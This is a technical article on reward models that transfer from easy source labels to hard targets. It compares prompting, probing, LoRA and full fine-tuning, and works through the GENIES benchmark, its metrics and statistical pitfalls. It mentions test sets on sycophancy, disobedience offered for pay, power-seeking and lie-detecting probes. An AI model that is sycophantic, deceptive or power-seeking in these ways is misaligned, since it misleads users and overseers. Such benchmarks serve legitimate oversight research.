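# Fine-tuning, prompting and probing as ways to build reward models that transfer

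## Reward models and the four ways of building one

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt, or picks the better of two answers. Most reward models are language models with a small change at the output end so that they produce a number instead of a next word. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two main uses for that number. Developers can sample many answers to one prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, or feed the scores into reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

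Some answers need no reward model, because a program can check them by running the code or comparing the result with a known solution. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes training with rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction-following, and a learned reward model for tasks that no verifier can check. People usually have to label those tasks, and labels get worse and more expensive as the questions get harder. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that PhD holders and PhD students can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe tasks that lack clear criteria and on which people make systematic errors, such as judging how much a set of experiments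 reveals about the safety of an AI system. Collecting more labels does not help with these tasks, because systematic errors do not average out.

So developers train the reward model on data whose labels they trust, called the source, and then apply it to different data whose labels they don't trust, called the target. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) gives an ambitious example of what developers hope for: a model trained to judge answers to "provide a grocery list for a healthy meal" might also judge attempts to make sweeping advances in AI safety research.

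This can work over shorter distances. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on competition mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 and used them to select among solutions to problems of all five levels. With 1,024 sampled solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the test set. A plain majority vote over 256 samples from generators of the same size, trained on easy problems, reached 43 to 46%. Sun and colleagues could measure this transfer only because the hard problems had known answers. Bowkis and colleagues stress that nobody can directly measure transfer to a task on which nobody can evaluate the answers.

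### From scores to preferences

Suppose a developer has a few hundred pairs of short answers to cooking questions. One question asks how to stop rice from sticking to the pot. The first answer recommends rinsing the rice and leaving the lid on, and the second recommends stirring it constantly. Anyone who cooks can label that pair. The developer wants to use a reward model built from these pairs on long university-level answers. For example, it takes mathematical training and patience to label a pair of page-long proofs that the limit of a uniformly convergent sequence of continuous functions is continuous, when one of them relies on an assumption that the problem does not grant.

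Write r(x, y) for the score that a reward model gives to answer y on prompt x. The usual way to turn two scores into a preference is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ is better than y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the labelled preference, averaged over all pairs:

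loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_good) − r(x, y_bad)).

Suppose the model gives the good rice answer 1.5 and the bad one 0.3. The difference is 1.2, the sigmoid of 1.2 is about 0.77, and the loss is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the sigmoid would be 0.23 and the loss 1.46. Equal scores give a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is σ(difference) − 1, which is −0.23 for the correctly ordered pair and −0.77 for the wrongly ordered one. A pair that the model gets wrong therefore has a stronger effect on training than a pair it gets right.

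Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a score of 1.5 has no meaning on its own. More important for transfer, the loss uses only scores and labels. If the better cooking answers also happen to be longer, a reward model that measures length will lower the loss about as well as one that measures good advice.

### What there is to read inside a transformer

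Of the four methods, all but prompting compute their score from numbers inside the language model rather than from its output text or word probabilities. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, uses 2,048 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, sixteen in this model. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them, so each token has one running vector that, at any depth, is the sum of everything the earlier components have added (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). The running vector at a given layer and token is called the hidden state or, among interpretability researchers, the residual stream.

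Two kinds of component add to each token's hidden state. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens; a head at the word "it" might copy over something about the noun that "it" stands for. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each token separately, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. In a model that generates text from left to right, attention heads draw only on the current token and the ones before it. Only the last token of an answer can therefore draw on the whole answer, so its hidden state is the natural place to probe for anything like an overall judgment.

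In ordinary use, the model multiplies the final layer's hidden states by a matrix to get a probability for every possible next token. Hidden states from the middle layers serve only as input to later layers, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can save them. These hidden states may not contain information about whether a proof is sound, and even if they do, that information may not lie along a single direction.

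### Four methods on the cooking answers

Prompting trains no parameters, and the score comes from either the model's output probabilities or the text of its verdict. In the zero-shot form, the developer ignores the cooking pairs and has the untuned model judge the two proofs. One way is likelihood scoring, which prefers the proof to which the model gives the higher average log probability per token. Another is to ask the model which proof is better. Few-shot prompting puts some of the cooking examples in the prompt before the mathematics question. Clymer and colleagues used five examples, and Hase and colleagues used eight or ten. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reward models that generate their judgments are more robust on unfamiliar data, while the RLHF textbook finds that they tend to perform worse than ordinary reward models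 on the standard evaluations. Both may be right, since the standard evaluations were not designed to test transfer, and both statements cover judges that are only prompted as well as judges trained for the task.

A linear probe keeps the language model frozen and fits a single direction in hidden-state space. The developer runs every cooking answer through the model, saves the hidden state h at the last token in some layer, and looks for a vector w such that the dot product w·h is higher for good answers than for bad ones. A mass-mean probe sets w to the average hidden state of the good answers minus that of the bad ones, while a logistic-regression probe finds w by optimisation. To judge the proofs, the developer computes w·h for each and compares the results. On Llama-3.2-1B, this means fitting 2,048 numbers. Probes can be fitted with little data; Hase and colleagues used 160 questions.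 A probe can also use a narrower input than the full hidden state. For example, the mass-mean probe in Clymer and colleagues combines the outputs of 48 attention heads. *OR Else* (2026) describes a similar but nonlinear method, which trains a small network of about a million parameters on top of a frozen Llama-3.2-1B.

Low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, change how the model computes while training few parameters. The developer freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices, to some or all of the weight matrices. For reward modelling, the developer also replaces the output layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with a reward head, a linear layer that turns the last hidden state into one number. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this method and trains the adapter and the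 head together on the Bradley–Terry loss. An adapter of rank 16 (the rank is the width of the thin matrices) on every weight matrix in the layers of Llama-3.2-1B has about 11 million parameters, a little under 1% of the model. The reward head then scores a proof from the last hidden state of a model that training on the cooking pairs has changed.

Full fine-tuning uses the same reward head but also trains all the weights beneath it. *CRISP* (2026), a project on judging cultural propriety, built two reward models this way from versions of the open model Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, starting each head from random values. On Llama-3.2-1B, the developer would adjust about 1.2 billion weights to fit a few hundred remarks about rice. The term is sometimes used a little loosely. Sun and colleagues call their method full fine-tuning, although they froze the embedding and normalisation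 layers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward head on a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters.

Probing and fine-tuning are more alike than their names suggest, because a reward head is itself a linear readout of the last layer. *CRISP* computes the score as w·h + b, where h is the hidden state of the last token at the last layer. The probe in Hase and colleagues computes w·h. The constant b cancels when two answers are compared, so the two formulas are equivalent for comparisons. If a developer froze everything under the head and trained only the head on the Bradley–Terry loss, the result would be a logistic-regression probe fitted to the differences between the hidden states of good and bad answers.

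Two differences remain between fine-tuning and probing. The first is whether the underlying model changes. Fine-tuning can strengthen a feature that the pretrained model represents only weakly, or build one that it lacks, whereas a probe can use only what the model already represents. But fine-tuning can also shift the hidden states towards whatever happens to separate good from bad cooking advice. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, report evidence consistent with that kind of drift in reward models trained with LoRA on another model's labels. The second difference is which layer is read. A reward head normally reads the last layer, while a probe can read any layer. With frozen models of images and text, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that the depth of the probe helped determine which signals it picked up.

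How a reward model computes its score can affect how well it transfers, even when everything else stays the same. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same data and loss. One used a linear head, and the other scored an answer by the probability the tuned model gave it, relative to the probability the original model gave it. Across six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the linear head held up better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. On mathematics and code, the probability-based version did as well or better. Which method transfers better therefore depends on what changes between source and target.

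### What can change between source and target

Any systematic difference between the two sets of data counts as a distribution shift. The move from rice to proofs contains several at once.

Difficulty is the shift that motivates this research. Clymer and colleagues define it by how many English speakers could evaluate the task. Hase and colleagues used six human measures of difficulty, including school grade, the number of reasoning steps and an expert's rating, and found that they correlate only weakly with one another, so "harder" covers several different shifts. A change of subject can happen with or without a change in difficulty. One of the 69 source–target pairs that Clymer and colleagues built goes from cooking to mathematics. In a shift of format, the task stays the same but its presentation changes. For example, the answers are in Spanish, have a comma after every word, or are written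 as a passage from a textbook.

Shifts in answer quality are easier to overlook. A developer may have labels only for pairs of poor answers but later need to choose between two good ones. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with programs. In their low-quality source, the preferred program contains one bug and the rejected program four or more, while the target contains better code. A reward model that has learned to detect badly broken code may have little basis for choosing between two programs that both run.

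Spurious cues are features that go with good answers in the source but not in the target. Length is the best documented. Longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in human preference data, so reward models learn length as a stand-in for quality, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds formatting, emoji and agreement with the user (sycophancy). *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models also respond to the styles of particular language model families. For example, length may go with quality in the cooking data because people who know more write more, but the flawed proof may be the longer one.

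Cues of this sort can push a reward model's accuracy far below 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss. A model that has learned a sound but limited rule from the cooking answers will only drift towards 50% as the material moves beyond what the rule covers. Clymer and colleagues trained LLaMA-30B, a model of about 30 billion parameters, with LoRA on visual-pattern puzzles, then tested it on questions whose tempting wrong answer is the one people tend to give. It chose correctly on 13% of the pairs. The same model reached 100% when tuned on questions of that type, so the low score came from something it had learned, not from a lack of ability. Scores near chance are harder to interpret. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score close to random on a test that controls for style, which could be because a cue offsets real knowledge or because the knowledge is missing.

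Real datasets usually differ in more than one way. Le and colleagues trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others that also record judgments of helpfulness but have different prompts, response styles and annotation rules. A model trained on HelpSteer3 did well on held-out examples from it and much worse on Anthropic's dataset. The cooking developer has the same problem. If accuracy drops from 95% on new cooking answers to 60% on the proofs, the subject, difficulty and length of the answers have all changed, so the developer can't tell from the drop alone which of these changes the reward model failed on.

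## Setting up a test of transfer

Without trusted labels for the proofs, the developer can't score the methods on them directly, but can use a similar target that has trustworthy labels, such as textbook exercises with published solutions. The developer fits each method on the cooking pairs and uses the target labels only for scoring. Clymer and colleagues compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. A method that fails the test will probably fail on the real proofs too. Passing is weaker evidence, because the proofs may differ from the exercises in a way that nobody thought to test.

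Their benchmark, GENIES, makes a good worked case because it puts several methods through many shifts under one set of rules.

### Keeping target data out of the fitting

In GENIES, a method may learn only from the source and may look at target examples only one at a time during testing. The second restriction prevents it from clustering the hidden states of all the target pairs into two groups, which would be unrealistically easy because most pairs set a clearly good answer against a clearly bad one. Clymer and colleagues also restrict generated training data, since new examples could fill in the gap between source and target that the test is meant to measure.

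The rules need to be this strict because even a few target examples in the training data can change the result. When Clymer and colleagues included 6 target examples among 650 training examples, LoRA's accuracy on the target changed completely for most of the shifts they tried. One exception was the shift from pairs where the better answer is shorter to pairs where it is longer. In that case, LLaMA-30B still used length even when a tenth of the training pairs came from the target.

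Target labels can also leak in through choices made outside training, such as which layer to probe, which checkpoint to keep and how to word the prompt. The mass-mean probe in GENIES uses only the attention heads that best classify the source examples, so target labels don't affect that choice. The LoRA runs lasted 100 steps of 32 examples, about five passes through the data, and Clymer and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. In a replication, computing that loss on held-out source pairs would keep target labels out of the choice of checkpoint.

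Recent probing work is often less strict about keeping target labels out of the choice of settings. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) correctly fits probes on the training and validation data of one coding benchmark and tests them on another. But for each transfer it reports the best result among several kinds of probe, and picking the best kind requires target labels. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) moves probes from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to a harder set of science questions, and reports the accuracy of the best layer on the test set. If the layer was chosen by test accuracy, the reported figure is somewhat too high. Neither practice ruins a study, but choosing settings this way helps methods with many settings more than methods with few.

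Some researchers allow target data on purpose. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* includes methods that fine-tune on the target domain or train on pseudo-labels, which a model assigns rather than a person. It finds that pseudo-labels can substantially reduce the loss of performance. A developer with thousands of unlabelled proofs might well want to try this, but the result wouldn't be directly comparable to that of a probe that has never seen a proof.

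### What GENIES contains

Every example in GENIES is an instruction with two answers, and a method's accuracy is the share of examples in which it ranks the better answer higher. Each training set has about 650 examples.

The 69 shifts fall into eight categories. Six contain what Clymer and colleagues call extreme shifts, which are large but don't target any particular mistake. Most of these change the subject, difficulty, answer quality or format. One category moves away from ordinary internet text, for example from normal Python to a made-up variant of its syntax. The other two categories test for specific failures. In one test, the instruction offers the responder $100 to disobey, and the better answer obeys anyway. Another shift trains on pairs in which the better answer pursues a goal and tests on pairs in which the better answer gives up power.

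ChatGPT wrote 24 of the 68 datasets entirely. Another 33 mix generated and existing text, and in most of these ChatGPT wrote only the worse answers. This could inflate the results of every trained method, because a reward model that had learned to recognise ChatGPT's style would appear to transfer if ChatGPT wrote the worse answers in both the source and the target. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels overall, but with only 14 of 23 in a dataset about which of two Reddit comments received more upvotes. With so few examples, that result is consistent with guessing, and this dataset is one of the targets in the final benchmark.

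All the methods ran on LLaMA-30B with each weight stored in four bits. Clymer and colleagues estimate that this lowers accuracy by roughly 5%. The loss applies to every method, so it affects the absolute figures more than the ranking.

*RMGAP* (2026), one of the newer benchmarks, has 1,097 test instances from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each instance has four answers in different styles and a set of prompts, written so that each answer is the preferred one for some of the prompts. This is a good check on whether a reward model follows what the prompt asks for. But the instances are only for evaluation, and comparing ways to build a reward model also requires a fixed source of data to build it from.

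### Three baselines

Whether 59% accuracy on the target is good depends on how accurate the untuned model already was and how accurate a model could become with labels from the target itself.

The zero-shot baseline is the accuracy of the untuned model. GENIES measures it with likelihood scoring, which requires no training. If a probe trained on the cooking labels reaches 85% on a target where likelihood scoring reaches 87%, the labels haven't improved accuracy on that target.

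For the upper end, Clymer and colleagues use target-tuned capability, which is the accuracy on the target after tuning on up to 650 target examples with the best of seven methods. LoRA was the best for 81% of the targets and the mass-mean probe for 13%. A developer needs this figure to tell whether a reward model does poorly in Spanish because it transfers badly or because the underlying language model barely knows Spanish. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind, a probe fitted on medical labels. A linear probe fitted on labels that record whether answers to science questions meet given criteria scored below that baseline when tested on medicine, with a macro-F1 of 0.718 (an accuracy-like score that gives each class equal weight).

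Target-tuned capability is an imperfect ceiling because tuning can teach a model a new skill or train it to rely on a spurious cue in the target. After fine-tuning, the small LLaMA-7B reached 99% on puzzles that ask for the second-densest of seven materials given a list of clues, and Clymer and colleagues suspect that it had learned a special-purpose routine. In their sycophancy sets, the right answer always goes with particular prompts, so they measured capability on versions without those prompts. If either problem remains, the ceiling is too high and every method seems to fall further short than it does.

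A random baseline belongs in the table, though people tend to leave it out because its score is already known. Probes, like tuned models, can do worse than chance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B that detect several kinds of lying. It measures them by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes all scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one, trained on lies told where the situation called for a lie, scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements. Reversing the sign of that probe would give 0.72, but a developer without target labels could not know that the sign was wrong.

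### From accuracy to elicitation

Let S be a method's accuracy on the target after fitting on the source, Z the zero-shot accuracy on the target, and T the target-tuned capability. Clymer and colleagues define two measures:

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

They describe elicitation as the share of examples a model gets right out of those it is capable of getting right. This description is a little generous because the measure also counts lucky guesses. For example, if T is 1, a coin toss has an elicitation of 0.5. Differential elicitation measures how much the source labels improve the untuned model's judgment, and it is negative when they make that judgment worse.

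The table gives worked examples for four shifts, using the accuracies that Clymer and colleagues report for LoRA. The last column gives the differential elicitation for a coin toss, (0.5 − Z) / T.

| Source → target | S | Z | T | Elicitation | Differential elicitation | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code → truthful_qa | 0.588 | 0.407 | 0.939 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| math → personality_traits | 0.650 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.65 | −0.22 | −0.37 |
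| code → wrong_arc | 0.424 | 0.184 | 0.952 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| raven_matrices → sycophancy_mimicry | 0.944 | 0.516 | 0.968 | 0.98 | 0.44 | −0.02 |

The truthful_qa set consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Likelihood scoring selects the misconception more often than not, since a popular mistake is also likely text. Training on programming problems raised accuracy by 18 points, but only to 9 points above chance, which is 35 points below what the model could do.

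Elicitation is slightly higher on personality_traits, at 0.65, even though training on mathematics lowered accuracy on the pairs from the untuned model's 87% to 65%. Anyone who looked only at elicitation would rank this transfer above the one to truthful_qa.

The strangest result is on wrong_arc, which consists of school science questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so the better answer is the false one. Likelihood scoring usually ranks the true answer higher, so it is right on only 18% of the pairs. The model trained on code is right on 42%. This 24-point gain is the second-highest differential elicitation in the table, but the model's accuracy is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

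So a high differential elicitation can simply mean that the zero-shot baseline was terrible. This happens throughout GENIES. Random choice has a differential elicitation of 0.52 on the shift from short to long answers, where likelihood scoring picks the wrong answer on most pairs, and −0.28 on the shift from easy to hard code. Averaged over all fifteen shifts, random choice is within about 0.02 of zero, level with zero-shot judgment. On the shifts that test for specific failures, it averages 0.08, compared with 0.09 for LoRA.

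The measure's range also differs between shifts. Its highest possible value is (T − Z) / T, which is 0.57 for truthful_qa and 0.13 for personality_traits. An average over shifts therefore depends mainly on how much a method improves results where the untuned model is bad. Across the fifteen GENIES shifts, a method that matched target-tuned capability on every shift would score 48%, so a score of 12% is a quarter of that maximum.

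### Supervision Gap Recovered

Hase and colleagues use a different ratio for the shift from easy to hard questions:

Supervision Gap Recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised).

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. Easy is the accuracy after fitting on easy questions, Hard is the accuracy after fitting on hard ones, and Unsupervised is the zero-shot accuracy. The ratio is 100% when easy labels work as well as hard ones, and 0% when they don't improve on zero-shot accuracy. Hase and colleagues usually found ratios between 70% and 100%. The ratio was lower when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college-level science and mathematics, it fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples in the prompt to 57% with third-grade ones.

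This ratio addresses the developer's question more directly than differential elicitation does, because it measures the share of the possible benefit that labels on easy questions deliver. But it is unstable when fitting on hard questions improves little on zero-shot accuracy, because that improvement is the denominator. Suppose zero-shot accuracy is 70%, fitting on hard questions gives 74%, and fitting on easy ones gives 73%. The ratio is 3/4, or 75%. If the hard-trained model had scored 72%, the ratio would be 3/2, or 150%. If it had scored 69%, the denominator would be negative and the ratio would be −300%, even though the easy-trained model's accuracy hadn't changed.

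Hase and colleagues had 603 college-level questions and needed 160 for training, which left 443 for testing. At an accuracy of 74%, the standard error on 443 questions is about 2 points, so changes of that size happen by chance.

The GENIES figures show the same problem. When target-tuned capability replaces Hard, the transfer from code to truthful_qa recovers 34% of the gap, but the transfer from mathematics to personality_traits recovers −173%, because a loss of 22 points is divided by a gap of 13. A single value like that would dominate an average over fifteen shifts. Differential elicitation avoids this by dividing by T, which is normally well above 0.5 with two answer choices. Supervision Gap Recovered is worth reporting when tuning on the target clearly beats zero-shot judgment, but always alongside the three accuracies.

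### How large a difference has to be

*evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluation results, points out that an evaluation score is an estimate from a limited set of questions, though researchers often report it without an error bar. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of p.

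Clymer and colleagues don't state the sizes of their test sets, but a reader can make a good guess from the reported accuracies. The three accuracies for truthful_qa, 0.5880, 0.4067 and 0.9387, match 441, 305 and 704 correct out of 750. The accuracies for two other targets also fit a test set of 750. Those for personality_traits fit 500, and those for wrong_arc fit any multiple of 125.

With 750 pairs, the accuracy of 0.588 on truthful_qa has a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.62, which is safely above chance. The 0.424 on wrong_arc is harder to interpret without knowing the size of the test set. With 500 pairs, the interval would be 0.38 to 0.47, and the model would be worse than chance. With only 125, it would be 0.34 to 0.51, and the model could be performing at chance.

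The difference between two methods' accuracies on separate sets of pairs has a larger error than either accuracy alone. If each method scores around 60% on 750 pairs, a gap of less than 5 points could easily be noise. Methods in a transfer test normally face the same pairs, which can make the error smaller. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends comparing models question by question and reporting the standard error of the differences. Pairs that both methods get right, or both get wrong, don't favour either. If n is the number of pairs, d the share that exactly one method gets right, and δ the difference in accuracy, the standard error of the difference is √((d − δ²)/n).

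Clymer and colleagues found that the LoRA-tuned model and likelihood scoring agree on 70% of target examples, so they disagree on 30% (d = 0.30). With 750 pairs, this lowers the margin of error from 5 points to about 4. If two methods agreed on 90% of the pairs, the margin would be a little over 2 points. By this standard, LoRA's 18-point gain over zero-shot judgment on truthful_qa is real. After training on mathematics, LoRA scored 2.7 points below zero-shot judgment on the set that offers rewards for disobedience, a difference that could be noise.

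These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, but often they aren't. *RMGAP* attaches three prompts with the same meaning to each answer, so three successes on those prompts are weaker evidence than three successes on unrelated prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

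The scores in GENIES are also not independent, because eight of its fifteen shifts use the same training data, a mixture of general instructions and exam questions. A quirk of that data can move all eight of a method's scores together. Adding test pairs would not fix this, nor would it reduce the variation from one training run to the next. Hase and colleagues accounted for that variation by repeating their experiments with five random selections of training data.

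The precision of an average over shifts depends more on the number of shifts than on the number of pairs. Sampling 500 to 750 pairs per shift adds less than one point of error to a fifteen-shift average. But LoRA's differential elicitation ranges from −0.17 to 0.30 across those shifts. If the fifteen are treated as a sample of all the shifts a developer might meet, this spread alone gives LoRA's average a standard error of about 4 points, and the true figure is probably larger because the shifts share a source. Comparing methods shift by shift removes some of that spread, for the same reason that comparing them pair by pair does.

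### How the choice of shifts tilts the result

LLaMA-30B tuned with LoRA already came close to its target-tuned capability on many of the 69 shifts. To make the benchmark harder, Clymer and colleagues kept fifteen varied shifts on which standard LoRA fine-tuning did not transfer well. This is a reasonable way to collect unsolved problems, but a poor way to compare LoRA with other methods, because it leaves out the shifts where LoRA did best.

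Suppose LoRA and a probe both average 70% over a large set of shifts, with the same spread, and their accuracies across shifts have a correlation of 0.7. If we keep only shifts on which LoRA does badly, so that its average there is 50%, the probe's expected average on those shifts is 70 − 0.7 × 20 = 56%. The probe leads by 6 points although neither method is better overall. Selecting on the probe's failures instead would give LoRA the same lead. This selection bias would vanish only if the accuracies were perfectly correlated. In GENIES, accuracy correlates across nearly all the methods, which limits the bias but doesn't remove it.

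The published averages fit this account. The mass-mean probe leads LoRA by 8 points of differential elicitation on the fifteen selected shifts. Across the full set, it leads by 5 points on the shifts that test for specific failures and has no lead on the extreme ones. Some of the 8 points may still be a real advantage on hard shifts, which are the ones that matter, but we can't tell how much from the selected fifteen.

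Choosing the hard shifts with a smaller model would remove only the part of the bias that comes from chance. LoRA's accuracies on LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-30B correlate at 0.95 across the 69 shifts, so selecting with the smaller model would yield mostly the same LoRA failures. It would be better to choose shifts before running any method, based on how the data differ, or to keep every shift on which at least one competing method fails. Reporting results on all 69 shifts would be simpler than either.

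## Zero-shot and few-shot prompting

Prompting needs no training, so it is the obvious method to try first. The zero-shot figures in GENIES come from likelihood scoring. Today, developers usually prompt a language model judge for a verdict instead, and the two methods can lead to different choices from the same pair of answers.

### Likelihood scoring

To score an answer y with n tokens, the developer feeds the model the prompt x followed by the answer and looks up the probability of each answer token given everything before it. The score is the average of the logarithms:

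L(x, y) = (1/n) × [ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

Suppose someone asks how to stop rice from sticking, and that each word of the two answers is one token. The probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum of logarithms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinse the rice first | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 | −3.44 | −0.86 |
| Stir constantly | 0.2, 0.25 | −3.00 | −1.50 |

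Rinsing has the higher average log-probability per token, L, but stirring has the higher sum, because rinsing is the longer answer and each extra token can only lower the sum. Many papers report perplexity, e^(−L), which is 2.4 for rinsing and 4.5 for stirring. The answer with the lower perplexity is preferred.

Dividing a likelihood score by the number of tokens doesn't remove its length bias. On the GENIES shift from short to long answers, judging from the published figures, likelihood scoring ranked the longer, better answer higher in at most about a fifth of the pairs.

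Likelihood scoring measures only how predictable a text is. Clymer and colleagues suggest that it can still identify better answers because there are many ways to answer badly and few ways to answer well, which makes competent answers easier to predict. It chose the better answer in 78% of pairs on the source data for their extreme shifts, and in 67% on the source data for the shifts that test for specific failures.

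The method fails on popular misconceptions, such as those in truthful_qa. For example, many recipes repeat the false claim that searing a steak seals in the juices. Even if the training data also includes the correction, a model may still assign the false answer a higher probability.

### Asking for a verdict

Instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests, so a developer can show such a model two answers and ask which is better. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical prompt, which instructs the model to compare two responses on quality, relevance and clarity, and to return "A" if the first is better and "B" if the second is. The developer can take the letter the model generates, or use the probabilities of the two letters to get a graded score.

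Judges often favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and average the results:

score of y = [P("A" when y comes first) + P("B" when y comes second)] / 2.

They use this formula with a model trained for the purpose, but it works for any judge. Suppose the probability of "A" is 0.8 when the rinsing answer comes first, and the probability of "B" is 0.4 when it comes second. The two verdicts contradict each other, since each favours whichever answer comes first. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.6, which favours the rinsing answer.

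*Consistent accuracy* is a stricter rule, which *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes as standard practice. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it chooses the better answer in both orders. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, and one that picks at random each time scores 25%. Both would score 50% under ordinary accuracy over both orders, so scores under the two rules aren't comparable.

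A developer can also have the model score each answer separately. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds that these scores can disagree with the same model's choices when it compares two answers directly, probably because the model has no well-calibrated scale of quality and, when scoring separately, no other answer to compare with.

### Why the two methods disagree

The main reason, as the steak question shows, is that likelihood scoring favors the answer that is more likely in ordinary text, while a verdict can draw on anything the model can work out about the two answers, including that one is a popular mistake. A verdict can also take account of an unusual instruction, such as a request for a wrong answer, which likelihood scoring mostly fails to do in GENIES.

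Extra words can also change a model's verdict on which of two answers is better. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had another model pad the worse answer in each pair. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, kept its original verdict in only 74% of cases, or 83% when it reasoned before answering.

The zero-shot baseline in GENIES averages 55% on the fifteen targets, but it uses LLaMA-30B, a model from early 2023 without instruction tuning. Qwen3-4B has less than a seventh as many parameters, but in tests by Jayarao and colleagues its plain verdicts averaged 79% over the four categories of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure progress. Still, a developer in 2026 should measure zero-shot accuracy again with a current judge before crediting a probe or a tuned model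 with an improvement.

### Five examples in GENIES

For the few-shot method, Clymer and colleagues placed five source examples ahead of the target instruction and computed the average log probability of each target answer as before. The examples made almost no difference, with an average differential elicitation of 1%. They report the correlation between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy as 0.92 in one place and 0.94 in another.

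Few-shot prompting helped little even without a shift. When the five examples came from the target itself, accuracy averaged 61%, compared with 55% for zero-shot judgment and 94% for LoRA. The poor results under a shift therefore don't by themselves show that prompting can't carry a preference across one.

The format of the examples probably explains this. Each of the five examples pairs an instruction with a response and includes no rejected answer or verdict, so the model isn't shown how to compare responses. The examples can make responses in a similar style more predictable, but the model is still scoring their likelihood rather than judging them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how labelled comparisons would affect an instruction-tuned judge.

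### What labelled examples can convey

Labelled comparisons in a prompt can show a judge model what form its verdict should take and which qualities count. For example, a few pairs of answers to cooking questions could show that a short, correct answer is better than a long, vague one. But they can't teach the model to find the unjustified step in a proof, and they can also lead it to rely on a spurious cue such as length.

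Jayarao and colleagues compared several ways to help the same models. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy in percent and its compute relative to the plain prompt.

| Prompt | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Seven labelled examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
| Written criteria | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
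| Reference answer from a stronger model | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

Examples helped on Safety, where the judge needs to know the policy, and on Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle. They added only 2 points on Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. On the smaller models, with 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, they changed Reasoning scores by less than a point in either direction. Letting the models think first raised Reasoning scores by about 20 points at all three sizes. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the developer with the proofs can expect far more improvement from letting the model think first than from adding cooking examples.

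Prompting with written criteria did best on Safety and used much less compute than prompting with seven examples. But its results benefit from knowledge of the benchmark, because Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate criteria for each part of it.

### Choosing the examples

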